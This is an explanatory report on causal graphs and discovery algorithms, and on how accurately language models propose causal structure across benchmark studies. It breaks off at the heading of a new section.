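# Trusting language models as sources of causal structure in scientific workflows

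## What is causal structure, and why ask a language model for it?

Causal structure is the pattern of which variables in a system affect which others. Data alone show only which variables go together. For example, heavy drinkers die younger on average, but they also differ from other people in income, diet and work, and a table of drinking habits and deaths does not separate these influences. An experiment can separate them, because the experimenter changes one variable and watches the rest. But many experiments would be too expensive, too slow or unethical, so researchers often rely on observational data (records of what happened without their intervention) and add assumptions about the causal structure. They have long taken these assumptions from subject experts and published studies. Some now ask a large language model for them, a program such as GPT-4 that has learned from a large amount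 of text to predict what comes next.

### Causal graphs

Researchers usually write such assumptions down as a causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG). This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025), a guide for clinical researchers, uses the example of whether heavy alcohol use (the treatment, or exposure) affects the risk of death (the outcome). The guide's graph has an arrow from drinking to death.

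The arrow from drinking to death is direct, meaning that drinking affects death in some way that doesn't pass through the graph's other variables. Whether an arrow is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. Drinking causes death through liver disease, accidents and other routes, but the arrow is still direct if the graph leaves those out. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) defines an arrow by an experiment in which every other variable in the graph is held fixed. Forcing the cause to vary then changes the effect, but forcing the effect to vary does not change the cause. An arrow doesn't show the size or sign of the effect.

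How to treat other variables depends on how they are causally related to drinking and death. Socioeconomic position affects both, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that distorts the association between them. In an example from Feeney and colleagues, fast food consumption is a mediator, because heavy drinking leads people to eat more fast food, which raises mortality. Someone who wants the total effect of drinking should adjust for socioeconomic position, for example by comparing drinkers and non-drinkers of similar socioeconomic position. They should not adjust for fast food, because that would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

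A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it is the least intuitive of these roles. Suppose that heavy drinking and heart disease both put people in hospital but are unrelated in the population. Among hospital patients, a person who does not drink heavily must be there for some other reason, so heart disease becomes more likely. A study confined to patients would then find less heart disease among the heavy drinkers, and drinking would look safer than it is. Selecting only patients is enough to create this bias, even if the study doesn't adjust for anything in a regression.

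The adjustment set is the set of variables that researchers hold fixed so that they can interpret an association as a causal effect. If socioeconomic position is the only confounder, the set contains only that variable. If dietary quality also affects both drinking and death, the set must include both variables, and a study that didn't record diet cannot remove the bias by adjustment. The graph determines the set, so a wrong arrow can lead to a wrong estimate even when the statistics are correct.

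### How a graph implies independence

A graph also has consequences that can be checked against data, and these come mostly from its missing arrows. Suppose that drinking affected mortality only through fast food, and that nothing else linked drinking and mortality. Then among people who eat the same amount of fast food, knowing who drinks would not help predict who dies. This is conditional independence, which means that two variables carry no information about each other once certain other variables are known. In symbols, A and B are independent given C when P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C).

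The general rule is called d-separation. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*, explain it in terms of open and blocked paths. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. Adjusting for a mediator or a confounder on the path blocks it. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it or for one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given the variables the analyst has adjusted for.

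Inferring a missing arrow from independence in the data requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This assumption can fail when effects cancel out. If drinking raised mortality along one path and lowered it by exactly the same amount along another, the two would look unrelated even though drinking affects mortality.

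### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Take two variables, heavy drinking and poor sleep, in an invented survey of 1,000 people. Of the 200 heavy drinkers, 80% sleep badly; of the other 800, 30% do. That description suits a world in which drinking disturbs sleep. But the same table contains 400 bad sleepers, of whom 40% drink heavily, and 600 good sleepers, of whom one in fifteen does, which suits a world in which bad sleepers turn to drink. Both descriptions give identical counts. Any joint distribution splits both ways,

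P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

so X→Y and Y→X fit observational data equally well, and a larger survey would not help.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. The chain A→B→C, the reversed chain A←B←C and the fork A←B→C all imply that A and C are independent given B, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. The collider A→B←C instead implies that A and C are independent but become dependent given B. Observational data can reveal the direction of some arrows only because of colliders like this one, whose two causes have no arrow between them.

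The alcohol example is hard because an arrow connects each pair of its three variables, socioeconomic position, drinking and death. The graph therefore implies no independences, and all six ways of orienting the arrows without a cycle are equivalent. We know from common sense that death comes last, which leaves two graphs. In one, socioeconomic position affects drinking and is a confounder. In the other, heavy drinking makes people lose their jobs, and socioeconomic position is a mediator. Both graphs fit the data equally well, but the analyst should adjust for socioeconomic position only in the first.

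Stronger assumptions can reveal whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If Y is a linear function of X plus independent noise, and at most one of X and the noise is normally distributed (Gaussian), then regressing Y on X leaves residuals independent of X, while regressing X on Y leaves residuals that depend on Y. Glymour and colleagues describe several methods that use such asymmetries. The normality condition may be less restrictive than it sounds. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis of 693 distributions from psychological studies in which only 5.5% were strictly normal. However, the direction becomes harder to detect as the data get closer to normal, and it cannot be recovered without some restriction on the form of the function.

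### How discovery algorithms work

Causal discovery infers a causal graph, or a class of equivalent graphs, from data under stated assumptions. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods, works by elimination. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on a graph of four abstract variables. A hypothetical graph from Hartwig and colleagues has the same shape, with sex and childhood nutrition both affecting height, and height affecting whether a person plays basketball.

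1. The algorithm joins every pair of variables with an undirected edge, six in all.
2. It removes the edge between any two variables that are independent. Sex and nutrition are, so that edge goes.
3. It removes edges between variables that are independent given one other variable, then two, and so on. Given height, neither sex nor nutrition predicts playing basketball, so two more edges go. Three remain, all of them touching height.
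4. It looks for colliders. Sex and nutrition became independent without height being held fixed, which could not happen if height were a link in a chain or a common cause. The algorithm therefore points both edges at height.
5. It orients what it can of the rest. An arrow from basketball into height would make height a collider between sex and basketball, which the tests in step 3 have excluded. The last arrow must run from height to basketball.

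Here the algorithm recovers the whole graph. It would find the right edges in a chain of three variables but leave them undirected, because the arrows differ between equivalent graphs.

Score-based search looks for the graph with the best score, which rewards a graph for making the data probable and penalises it for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which can be written as ln L − (k/2) ln n, where L is the highest likelihood the graph can achieve, k is its number of parameters and n is the sample size. Scoring every graph quickly becomes infeasible, since four variables already allow 543 DAGs and ten allow more than 10<sup>18</sup>. Greedy Equivalence Search, a widely used method, starts with no edges, adds whichever edge most improves the score until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. In the standard linear-Gaussian and discrete settings,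 equivalent graphs get equal scores, so the search, like PC, cannot distinguish between them.

### Where outside knowledge comes in, and what it costs

Both methods are correct in the limit of unlimited data, given faithfulness and no unmeasured confounders. Real studies have limited data and usually can't guarantee that every confounder was measured. In PC, one mistaken independence test can affect the whole graph, as Zhu and colleagues note. Variants such as Fast Causal Inference allow for hidden confounders but leave more edges ambiguous. Outside knowledge helps with all of these problems. Someone who knows that sex at birth precedes height can forbid an arrow from height to sex before the search begins, and an expert in the field can point out that a data set lacks an important common cause.

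Getting that knowledge from people is slow. A graph of 12 variables has 66 pairs to consider, and one of 50 has 1,225. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) reviewed published health graphs in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* and found a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) describes questioning an expert about every edge as infeasible even for moderately sized graphs, and adds that people find it hard to express beliefs as probabilities.

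*Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-and-a-half-hour session, with three facilitators, to draw graphs for online consultation in English primary care. The 20 participants were patients, clinicians, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives. The plan was to start with every arrow present and ask which ones the group could drop, but the participants spent most of the discussion naming confounders, and the research team had to complete the arrows afterwards. The final graph for the effect on hospital use had 15 confounders. Seven came from both the experts and the team's own literature-based graph, six came only from the research team, and two, patients' level of English and their digital literacy, came only from the experts.

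Experts also disagree, or differ widely in how confident they are. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants about pairs of variables in Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Participants broadly agreed on some pairs and gave widely varying answers on others, and some were emphatic almost throughout. The comparison uses absolute scores, so it measures how strongly people held a view, not whether they were right. Feeney and colleagues advise researchers who cannot reach consensus to keep several candidate graphs and check whether the conclusions hold under each.

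Not every arrow needs this effort. *Urinary tract infections in children*, which presents a diagnostic model, describes many of the relationships as uncontroversial, though building the model still took multiple workshops with specialists from six fields. Many published graphs seem to have had much less scrutiny. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, a review from January 2026, examined 72 graphs and found no stated grounds for the arrows in 50 of them and any report of expert involvement for only 11. So the realistic alternative to asking a language model is often a graph that a few authors drew without explaining their choice of arrows.

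### What researchers ask a model for

A language model can answer 66 questions in minutes, and it has been trained on more of the medical literature than the participants in any workshop could read. In *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, researchers gave GPT-4 only the variable labels from their data set and had it draft a graph. They treated it as an "imperfect domain expert" alongside clinicians and published studies. Such requests take four main forms.

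- **Edges or whole graphs.** The researcher asks whether drinking directly affects death, pair by pair, or asks for the full set of arrows at once.
- **Causal order.** The researcher asks only which variables lie upstream of which. Drinking comes before death whether or not fast food is in the graph, so the answer does not depend on separating direct from indirect effects. Lin and colleagues argue that order is the more robust thing to ask an imperfect expert about, since separate answers about edges can add up to a cycle. An order alone leaves open which arrows exist.
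- **Confounders.** The researcher names a treatment and an outcome and asks what to adjust for, with no need for a complete graph.
- **Prior distributions for effects.** The researcher asks how large an effect is likely to be, and how uncertain that is, before seeing the data. A reply might put the most plausible increase in mortality from heavy drinking at 50%, with a range around it, for use in a Bayesian analysis, which combines such a starting belief with the data.

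All four face a serious objection. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that an arrow from a language model may reflect background knowledge, common belief, the wording of the prompt or plain invention, and that once the arrow has entered a discovery algorithm, these are hard to separate from the evidence in the data. Human experts can be wrong for similar reasons. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, notes that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation. This is a reason to measure the accuracy of both models and experts.

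### Scoring a proposed graph

Researchers measure a proposed graph's accuracy by comparing it with a reference graph that they take to be true. Suppose the reference is the basketball graph, which has three arrows: sex→height, nutrition→height and height→basketball. A model proposes four: sex→height, height→basketball, height→nutrition and sex→basketball. The first two are right, the third is reversed, and the fourth is extra. The extra arrow is a plausible mistake, since sex does affect basketball in this graph, but only through height.

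Precision is the share of proposed edges that are right, here 2/4. Recall is the share of true edges that the model proposed, here 2/3. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), or 0.57. Structural Hamming distance counts the additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the proposal into the reference, so lower is better. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) counts a reversal as one change, and by that convention the distance here is 2.

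| Proposed graph | Edges | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's proposal | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Every pair joined, in a correct causal order | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3 |
| No edges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A graph that joins every pair of variables scores better than the model's proposal on F1 but worse on Hamming distance. F1 can overrate crowded graphs, which matters because language models tend to propose too many edges. Hamming distance can overrate sparse graphs when there are few true arrows. On the Asia network, which has eight true arrows, an empty graph has a distance of 8, while a proposal that found all eight and added nine false ones would score worse, at 9.

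Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) counts an edge as correct whichever way it points. By that rule, the same graph proposed by the model has three correct edges out of four and an F1 of 0.86.

Comparing a graph with random ones guards against some of this. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) paired each graph its algorithm estimated with a random DAG on the same variables with the same number of edges, and checked how often the random graph did at least as well. The same check works for a graph from a language model. In the basketball example, a random DAG with four arrows gets one arrow right on average, while the model's graph gets two right.

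## How is a causal graph drawn from a language model, and how accurate is it?

A researcher can ask a language model about two variables at a time or for the whole graph at once. Models that judge each pair in isolation tend to connect far too many pairs, while models given the full list of variables draw fewer false arrows but miss many true ones. Most methods give the model only the variables' names and descriptions, without any data.

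### Asking about every pair

The simplest method is to ask the model about each pair of variables. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) used it to draw a whole graph in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. The prompt describes two variables, such as drinking and sleep, and offers three answers: changing the first changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or there is no causal relationship. For n variables, the researcher repeats this for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs and draws an arrow wherever the answer is one of the first two. Some later studies ask about each direction separately, which doubles the number of questions and allows a yes in both directions.

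The graph of Kıcıman and colleagues had 12 variables, so it took 66 questions, one for each pair of variables. In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate that a graph of 221 variables about nerve damage and pain would take 24,310 questions.

Pairwise questions also have a defect that a more knowledgeable model would not fix. Whether an arrow is direct depends on the graph's other variables, which these questions leave out. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) work out what happens with a perfect expert, who knows every cause and effect in the domain. In the earlier basketball graph, for example, sex and childhood nutrition affect playing only through height. Asked whether each one affects playing basketball, the expert says yes to both. The finished graph then has five arrows instead of the true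 three, with a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, although every answer was correct. In general, the graph gains one false arrow for each pair in which one variable affects the other only indirectly.

People have trouble with these questions too. Vashishtha and colleagues asked them of 15 annotators with undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. On a seven-variable version of the Asia lung network, which has eight true arrows, the annotators' graphs contained cycles and had an average Hamming distance of 11.67 from the true graph, compared with 8 for an empty graph.

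### Expanding from the first causes

Jiralerspong and colleagues cut the number of questions by asking the model for all the effects of one variable at once. Their breadth-first search starts with the variables that have no causes in the graph and works outward.

1. The model reads the full list and picks out the variables that nothing else on the list affects. These form a queue.
2. For the first variable in the queue, the model selects every variable that it causes. The prompt includes the arrows found so far.
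3. A program adds each new arrow unless it would close a cycle, and puts newly reached variables at the end of the queue.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the queue is empty.

This takes at most n + 1 questions, but *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) notes that the search commits to each expansion. An early mistake stays in every later prompt. The program also rejects any arrow that would close a cycle, so a wrong arrow added first can block a correct one.

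### Asking for an order

Vashishtha and colleagues respond to the perfect-expert problem by asking for less. Their expert drew two false arrows but never put an effect before its cause, so the order of the variables was correct. They therefore keep only the order, and they get it from groups of three variables:

1. A program lists every possible triplet, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 in all.
2. The model draws a small graph without cycles for each triplet.
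3. Each pair of variables appears in n − 2 triplets, so it collects that many votes for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. The majority wins, and a stronger model breaks ties.
4. If the combined graph still contains cycles, the program drops the arrows on which the votes were most divided. It then reads off an order.

The researchers score an order by counting the true arrows that run backwards in it. On Child, a graph of heart disease in newborns with 20 variables and 25 arrows, pairwise questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more than 3,000 cycles, so there was no order to score. Triplet questions produced no cycles and only one backward arrow. The pairwise method also failed with GPT-4, which produced more than 10,000 cycles on the same graph.

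Vashishtha and colleagues also report that two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, beat pairwise GPT-4 when they worked with triplets. The small models did produce fewer cycles, but their orders for Child put 17 and 12 of the 25 true arrows backwards. A random order would reverse 12.5 on average, so an order can be free of cycles and still contain no information about causal direction.

### One prompt, or a hundred documents

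A researcher can also list all the variables in a single prompt and ask for all the arrows. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) compared this method with the others and with some more elaborate versions of it. In one, a second prompt tells the model to remove any incorrect arrows from its graph. In another, three simulated experts each draw a graph and vote on the arrows.

Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, use a less direct method that does not require a starting list of variables. They had a model write 100 analytical documents on a topic, such as how President Trump's deal-making might affect Japan's economy. The model then extracted the events in each document, and a clustering program merged different phrasings of the same event. This produced a table with one row per document, showing which of 30 events it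 mentioned. The researchers ran PC and other causal discovery algorithms on the table as if it were observational data.

An arrow in this graph describes how mentions of events are related in the model's writing, which may differ from how the events are related in the world. For example, one of the 30 "events" was the monitoring of US policy, a phrase analysts often end with, and the graph placed it downstream of several economic variables. Kameyama and colleagues call the result a "hypothesis map" and give no accuracy score because there is no reference graph for the topic.

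| Method | Questions for n variables | n = 12 | n = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, both directions in one question | n(n − 1)/2 | 66 | 2,415 |
| Pairs, each direction separately | n(n − 1) | 132 | 4,830 |
| Breadth-first search | at most n + 1 | 13 | 71 |
| Triplets | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 220 | 54,740 |
| Whole graph in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled documents | about 230 with 100 documents and 30 events | – | – |

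### The early scores

Some early results looked very good on a small graph but were weaker on larger ones. Jiralerspong and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on the Asia network. Using breadth-first search, it proposed seven of the eight true arrows and no false ones, for an F1 of 0.93. The best statistical algorithm in their comparison reached 0.82 with 10,000 rows of data. However, the model may have memorised Asia, which is a textbook example from 1988. On the larger Child network, 12 of its 27 proposed arrows were correct (F1 0.46). On the 221-variable pain graph, it found about a quarter of the 770 true arrows (F1 0.35), while the statistical methods that could run scored below 0.10. The model's scores are each the best from four settings of its randomness.

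Pairwise questions did much worse in the same study. GPT-4 drew 20 edges for the Asia graph, seven of them correct, and 61 for the Child graph, ten of them correct.

### Two and a half million questions

In August 2026, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues reported a far larger test of pairwise questions in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They took six of the 35 published graphs in CausalGraphBench and asked 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) about every ordered pair of variables. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families; seven had 4 to 14 billion parameters and five had 31 to 72 billion. Each question came in five styles: names only, names with definitions, definitions with a request to reason step by step, five worked examples, and worked examples with reasoning. In total, the models were asked about 2.5 million questions, each requiring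 a yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 100.

The averages for the five larger models, over all prompt styles, were as follows.

| Graph | Subject | Variables | True arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | Lung disease | 7 | 8 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 0.680 |
| River Status | River ecology | 15 | 25 | 0.216 | 0.597 | 0.299 |
| COVID | Vaccine risks and benefits | 20 | 26 | 0.412 | 0.545 | 0.403 |
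| Coal Gasifier | Industrial failures | 39 | 39 | 0.069 | 0.505 | 0.095 |
| Hepar2 | Liver disorders | 70 | 123 | 0.086 | 0.593 | 0.143 |
| Munin1 | Nerve and muscle tests | 186 | 273 | 0.018 | 0.480 | 0.031 |

Recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, so the models almost always drew too many arrows. Larger models did better on the easier graphs, raising F1 from 0.280 to 0.403 on COVID, but made no difference on Munin1. The models did better on COVID than on the smaller River Status graph, so difficulty depends on more than graph size. COVID may be easier because its variables refer to widely known facts about public health.

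Prompt style changed how many arrows a model drew more than how well it chose them. Given definitions, Llama-3.3-70B found 16% of the true arrows on average. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model found 84%, but its precision fell from 0.295 to 0.204. Worked examples also often raised recall. This may be partly because three of the five examples show a causal link, while in the graphs the share of ordered pairs with an arrow ranges from one in 126 to about one in five.

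Kumar and colleagues then sorted the pairs that have no arrow from A to B into three groups. The models wrongly answered yes for 36.0% of the pairs where the true arrow runs from B to A, 40.0% of those where A affects B only through other variables, and 28.2% of the rest. Among the wrong answers with a readable confidence score, the stated confidence was 80 or more for 84.6% of the reversed arrows, 80.8% of the indirect ones and 78.4% of the rest.

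Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise that two variables are causally related but get the directness or the direction wrong. The figure for indirect pairs needs some care, because a perfect expert would have said yes to every one of them. Most of the prompts ask whether A causes B and mention directness only when requesting a confidence score, and none lists the graph's other variables.

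That excuse does not cover the 28.2%. In those pairs the reference graph contains no route from A to B at all, and because such pairs are so common, they account for 89% of the false arrows. (Munin1 supplied 83% of the questions, so the pooled rates mostly describe that graph. The rate for indirect pairs was higher than for the remaining pairs on all six graphs, however.)

Asking about both directions in one question did not reliably help. Kumar and colleagues tried this with four of the models on four of the graphs, with "no direct edge" as a third option. F1 rose for three models, but of those only Gemma-4-31B also drew graphs with fewer errors. Llama-3.3-70B found 80% of the true arrows, up from 8%, but its graphs had about four times as many errors. On Munin1, it drew an arrow for 91% of the pairs that have none.

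### Why the error rate hurts large graphs most

An error rate of 28% may sound tolerable for a rough draft. It is not tolerable in a large graph, because nearly all pairs of variables have no arrow between them. Suppose that E ordered pairs have an arrow and N do not, that the model finds a share r of the true arrows, and that it wrongly says yes to a share f of the other pairs. Then

precision = rE / (rE + fN).

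Hepar2 has 70 variables and therefore 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs, of which 123 have an arrow and 4,707 do not. At a false-positive rate of 28.2%, a model draws 4,707 × 0.282 ≈ 1,327 false arrows. The 12 models found 57% of the true arrows on average, or about 70, so about 70 of the roughly 1,400 arrows drawn are right, a precision of 5%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5% for half of the arrows to be right. On AsiaM, which has 34 pairs without an arrow, a rate of 28.2% would produce only nine or ten false arrows.

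The 28.2% is an average over all six graphs, but the results for Hepar2 are not much better. The Hamming distances that Kumar and colleagues report for Hepar2 convert back to about 920 errors per graph for the larger models and 1,280 for the smaller ones, including about 50 missed arrows.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher does next. Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal (2026) argue in *MaSCoD* that leaving a true arrow out of a first draft is worse than including a false one, because a later step can remove a false arrow, but nobody may ever examine a missing one. A list of 1,400 candidate arrows for Hepar2 contains 57% of the true arrows, compared with about 29% for the same number of pairs picked at random. But whoever checks the list would have to reject 19 arrows for each one they keep, and 53 true arrows would be missing from it.

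### Can confidence pick out the right arrows?

If the models were more confident when they were right, a researcher could keep the confident answers and discard the others. For this, confidence only has to rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is a stricter standard, under which answers given with 80% confidence must be right 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tested four measures of confidence for both ranking and calibration. The table shows the ranking results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

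| Measure | What it records | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives with its answer | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| Token probability | The model's internal probability of "yes" against "no" | 0.611 | 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | The share of the five prompt styles that lead to the majority answer | 0.661 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | The share of models in the same size group that give the majority answer | 0.692 | 0.704 |

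Stated confidence scored below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to come with higher numbers than right ones. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. Two of them ask, without giving examples, for the model's confidence that A directly causes B. The reply "No, 5%" could then mean a 5% chance that A directly causes B, but the scoring formula treats it as 5% confidence in "no". This ambiguity doesn't affect the false arrows, where the answer was yes and the number was usually high.

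Token probabilities were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Rescaling them can make a model look less certain, but it does not change its answers.

Agreement among the five prompt styles did better. If four of them lead to "yes", the agreement is 0.8. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the larger models' arrows with agreement of at least 0.8, the graphs lost 44.7% of their arrows and precision rose from 0.250 to 0.331. F1 barely changed, from 0.314 to 0.310, because the filter also removed some true arrows. Roughly, if 25 of 100 proposed arrows are right, the filter keeps 55 arrows, 18 of them right. This leaves a shorter list to check but requires asking every question five times.

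Agreement also had the lowest average calibration errors, but its advantage was not statistically significant across the six graphs (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.1875). This is weak evidence against agreement, because the test could not have reached significance with so few graphs. The smallest p-value that a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give on six graphs is 2/64, or about 0.031, when one measure beats the other on every graph. Comparing four measures in pairs takes six tests, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six, which gives 0.1875. A test on more of the 35 graphs could settle the matter. Even then, agreement would show only that an answer is stable, and models that learned from similar texts can agree on the same mistake.

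### When the model sees every variable

The comparison by Babakov and colleagues suggests that many of the extra arrows come from asking narrow questions. They tested GPT-4o on graphs of up to ten variables and counted errors per true arrow.

| Method | False arrows per true arrow | Missed arrows per true arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Triplets | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.61 | 0.58 |
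| One prompt | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Babakov and colleagues think that asking about only two or three variables leads the model to overestimate the links between them and take too little account of the others. Triplets did poorly in their tests, although Vashishtha and colleagues found them more accurate than breadth-first search. This may be because the triplet method is designed to put variables in order, and here it had to produce a graph. Babakov and colleagues also used a basic version of the pairwise method and acknowledge that they may have reproduced other people's methods imperfectly. Elaborating the single prompt made no significant difference to GPT-4o's results over the full set of graphs.

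Asking for the whole graph in one prompt takes little compute and produces fewer false arrows, but the graphs are still poor. For every true arrow across all 35 graphs, GPT-4o drew 0.33 false arrows and made 0.68 omissions. That is about one error per true arrow, the same as an empty graph, which omits them all. On large graphs, the model sometimes hit its output limit before it finished listing the arrows.

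Language models prompted for a whole causal graph seem to be strongest at getting the direction of arrows right. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) sent whole-graph prompts to three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, for 26 networks of 8 to 70 variables. They disguised the variable names to make recall of the published graph less likely, and merged 18 replies for each network. The merged graphs contained 60% of the true arrows, and 96% of those pointed the right way. Only 7% of the false arrows were reversals of true ones, while 31% linked a cause directly to an effect that it influences only through a mediator. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the disguised descriptions with access to the original network and paper, so they may contain some causal hints.

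These figures look much better than those from Kumar and colleagues' study, where models answered yes to 36% of reversed pairs. The two results are compatible because Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, so a model could answer yes to both, whereas a model that must write down one arrow can give only one direction.

### Splitting a large graph into parts

Accuracy falls as graphs get larger, so one approach is to divide a large graph into smaller ones. Babakov and Bugarín-Diz (2026) tried this on CausalGraphBench in *Decomposition Does Not Help*. A program grouped variables with similar descriptions, a language model drew a graph for each group, and the model then added arrows between groups, one pair of groups at a time.

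Grouping the variables sharply increased errors. The four models tested made between 1.57 and 1.71 errors per variable with one prompt for the whole graph, and between 2.74 and 3.52 with groups. The increase was largest on graphs of 80 or more variables, where grouping should have helped most. On these graphs, the errors of GLM-5, an open-weight model, rose from 2.81 per variable to more than eight. Comparing each group with only its three or five nearest neighbours did not help much.

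Babakov and Bugarín-Diz suggest that variables with similar meanings need not be close in the causal graph. Conversely, smoking can cause shortness of breath, but the two phrases have little in common. Splitting the list also brings back the weakness of pairwise questions, because the mediator between two variables may be in another group that the model isn't given at the same time.

### How newer models do

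The single-prompt figures in that study are among the few that cover recent closed models. The four models tested had similar error rates, with GPT-5.4 (March 2026) at 1.71 errors per variable, GPT-5.2 at 1.67, and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120b and GLM-5 at 1.68 and 1.57. The median graph in the collection has 16 variables and 21 arrows, so an empty graph would have about 1.3 errors per variable. By this rough comparison, none of the four did better than an empty graph, though the measure counts each reversed arrow as two errors, and an empty graph would be useless.

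In another test, reported in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored almost 1.00 on every measure and DeepSeek-R1 came close behind. But the test used only one graph, Asia, which has eight well-known variables. GPT-5.2 made 1.67 errors per variable across CausalGraphBench, so its Asia score is a poor guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

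The study by Patel and colleagues is more useful for its other two findings. The first concerns models that decline to answer. They asked each model how likely an arrow was and, separately, how likely it was that there was none, and treated inconsistent or borderline replies as "uncertain". Their adjusted scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP + α·UN) and recall = TP / (TP + FN + β·UE),

where TP, FP and FN count the correct, false and missed arrows, and UN and UE count the uncertain replies about absent and true arrows. The weights α and β run from 0 (uncertainty costs nothing) to 1 (it counts as an error). Suppose that a model gets five of eight arrows right, misses one and is uncertain about two, and that it also draws one false arrow and is uncertain about four empty pairs. Its F1 is 0.83 if uncertainty is free and 0.56 if it counts in full. In the experiment, full weights lowered GPT-4o's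 score by 0.29 and that of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B by 0.44, while GPT-5.2 stayed almost level.

The scores also depend heavily on how the variables are described. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.293 with names alone and 0.842 with the richest descriptions, while the larger GPT-4.1 rose only from 0.706 to 0.824. The richest descriptions included explicit causal hints, so part of the gain came from telling the model the answer. A scientist who writes careful descriptions may include such hints without noticing, and then mistake the resulting graph for independent confirmation.

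Nakada and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 judges pairs of variables better if it first considers third variables. In their method, the model proposes possible common causes, mediators and common effects for each ordered pair, and three simulated specialists then vote on whether a direct arrow remains. They compared this with a version in which the model had to identify the third variable while judging the pair. On three small graphs of 5, 6 and 11 variables, naming the third variables beforehand raised recall and F1 with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. It also raised the false-positive rate, which is surprising because the perfect-expert argument implies that naming a mediator should remove false direct arrows. Patel and colleagues saw something similar in weaker models, several of which drew an arrow directly from smoking to shortness of breath although the effect was described as running through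 disease.

GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model in any of these tests, and stronger models have come out since. Kumar and colleagues tested no closed models, so the error rates they found may not apply to the best current systems. But even a stronger model cannot determine which variables are missing from a question.

### What counts as the right graph

All of these scores treat a published graph as the truth, but each graph reflects choices that its makers could have made differently. For example, the Asia network contains a variable called "either", which is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Arrows run from both diseases to this variable, and from there to the X-ray result and to shortness of breath. Many researchers remove the variable because it has no medical meaning of its own, which produces the seven-variable AsiaM. A direct arrow from lung cancer to shortness of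 breath is therefore counted as correct when the reference graph is AsiaM and as an error when it is Asia.

Most reference graphs have had less scrutiny than Asia. Babakov and colleagues copied 16 of their 35 by hand from diagrams in papers, and Kumar and colleagues had no second expert's version of any graph to check the first against. Some of the 1,300 arrows counted as false for a graph like Hepar2 may therefore be real effects that its makers left out or considered too weak to draw. This makes the absolute error rates less certain than the comparisons between methods on the same graph. The pairwise results would probably still be poor if the missing arrows were added, since Hepar2 would need about six times as many arrows as its makers drew for even half of the proposed ones to be right.

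## Does the model recite the literature or reason about causes?

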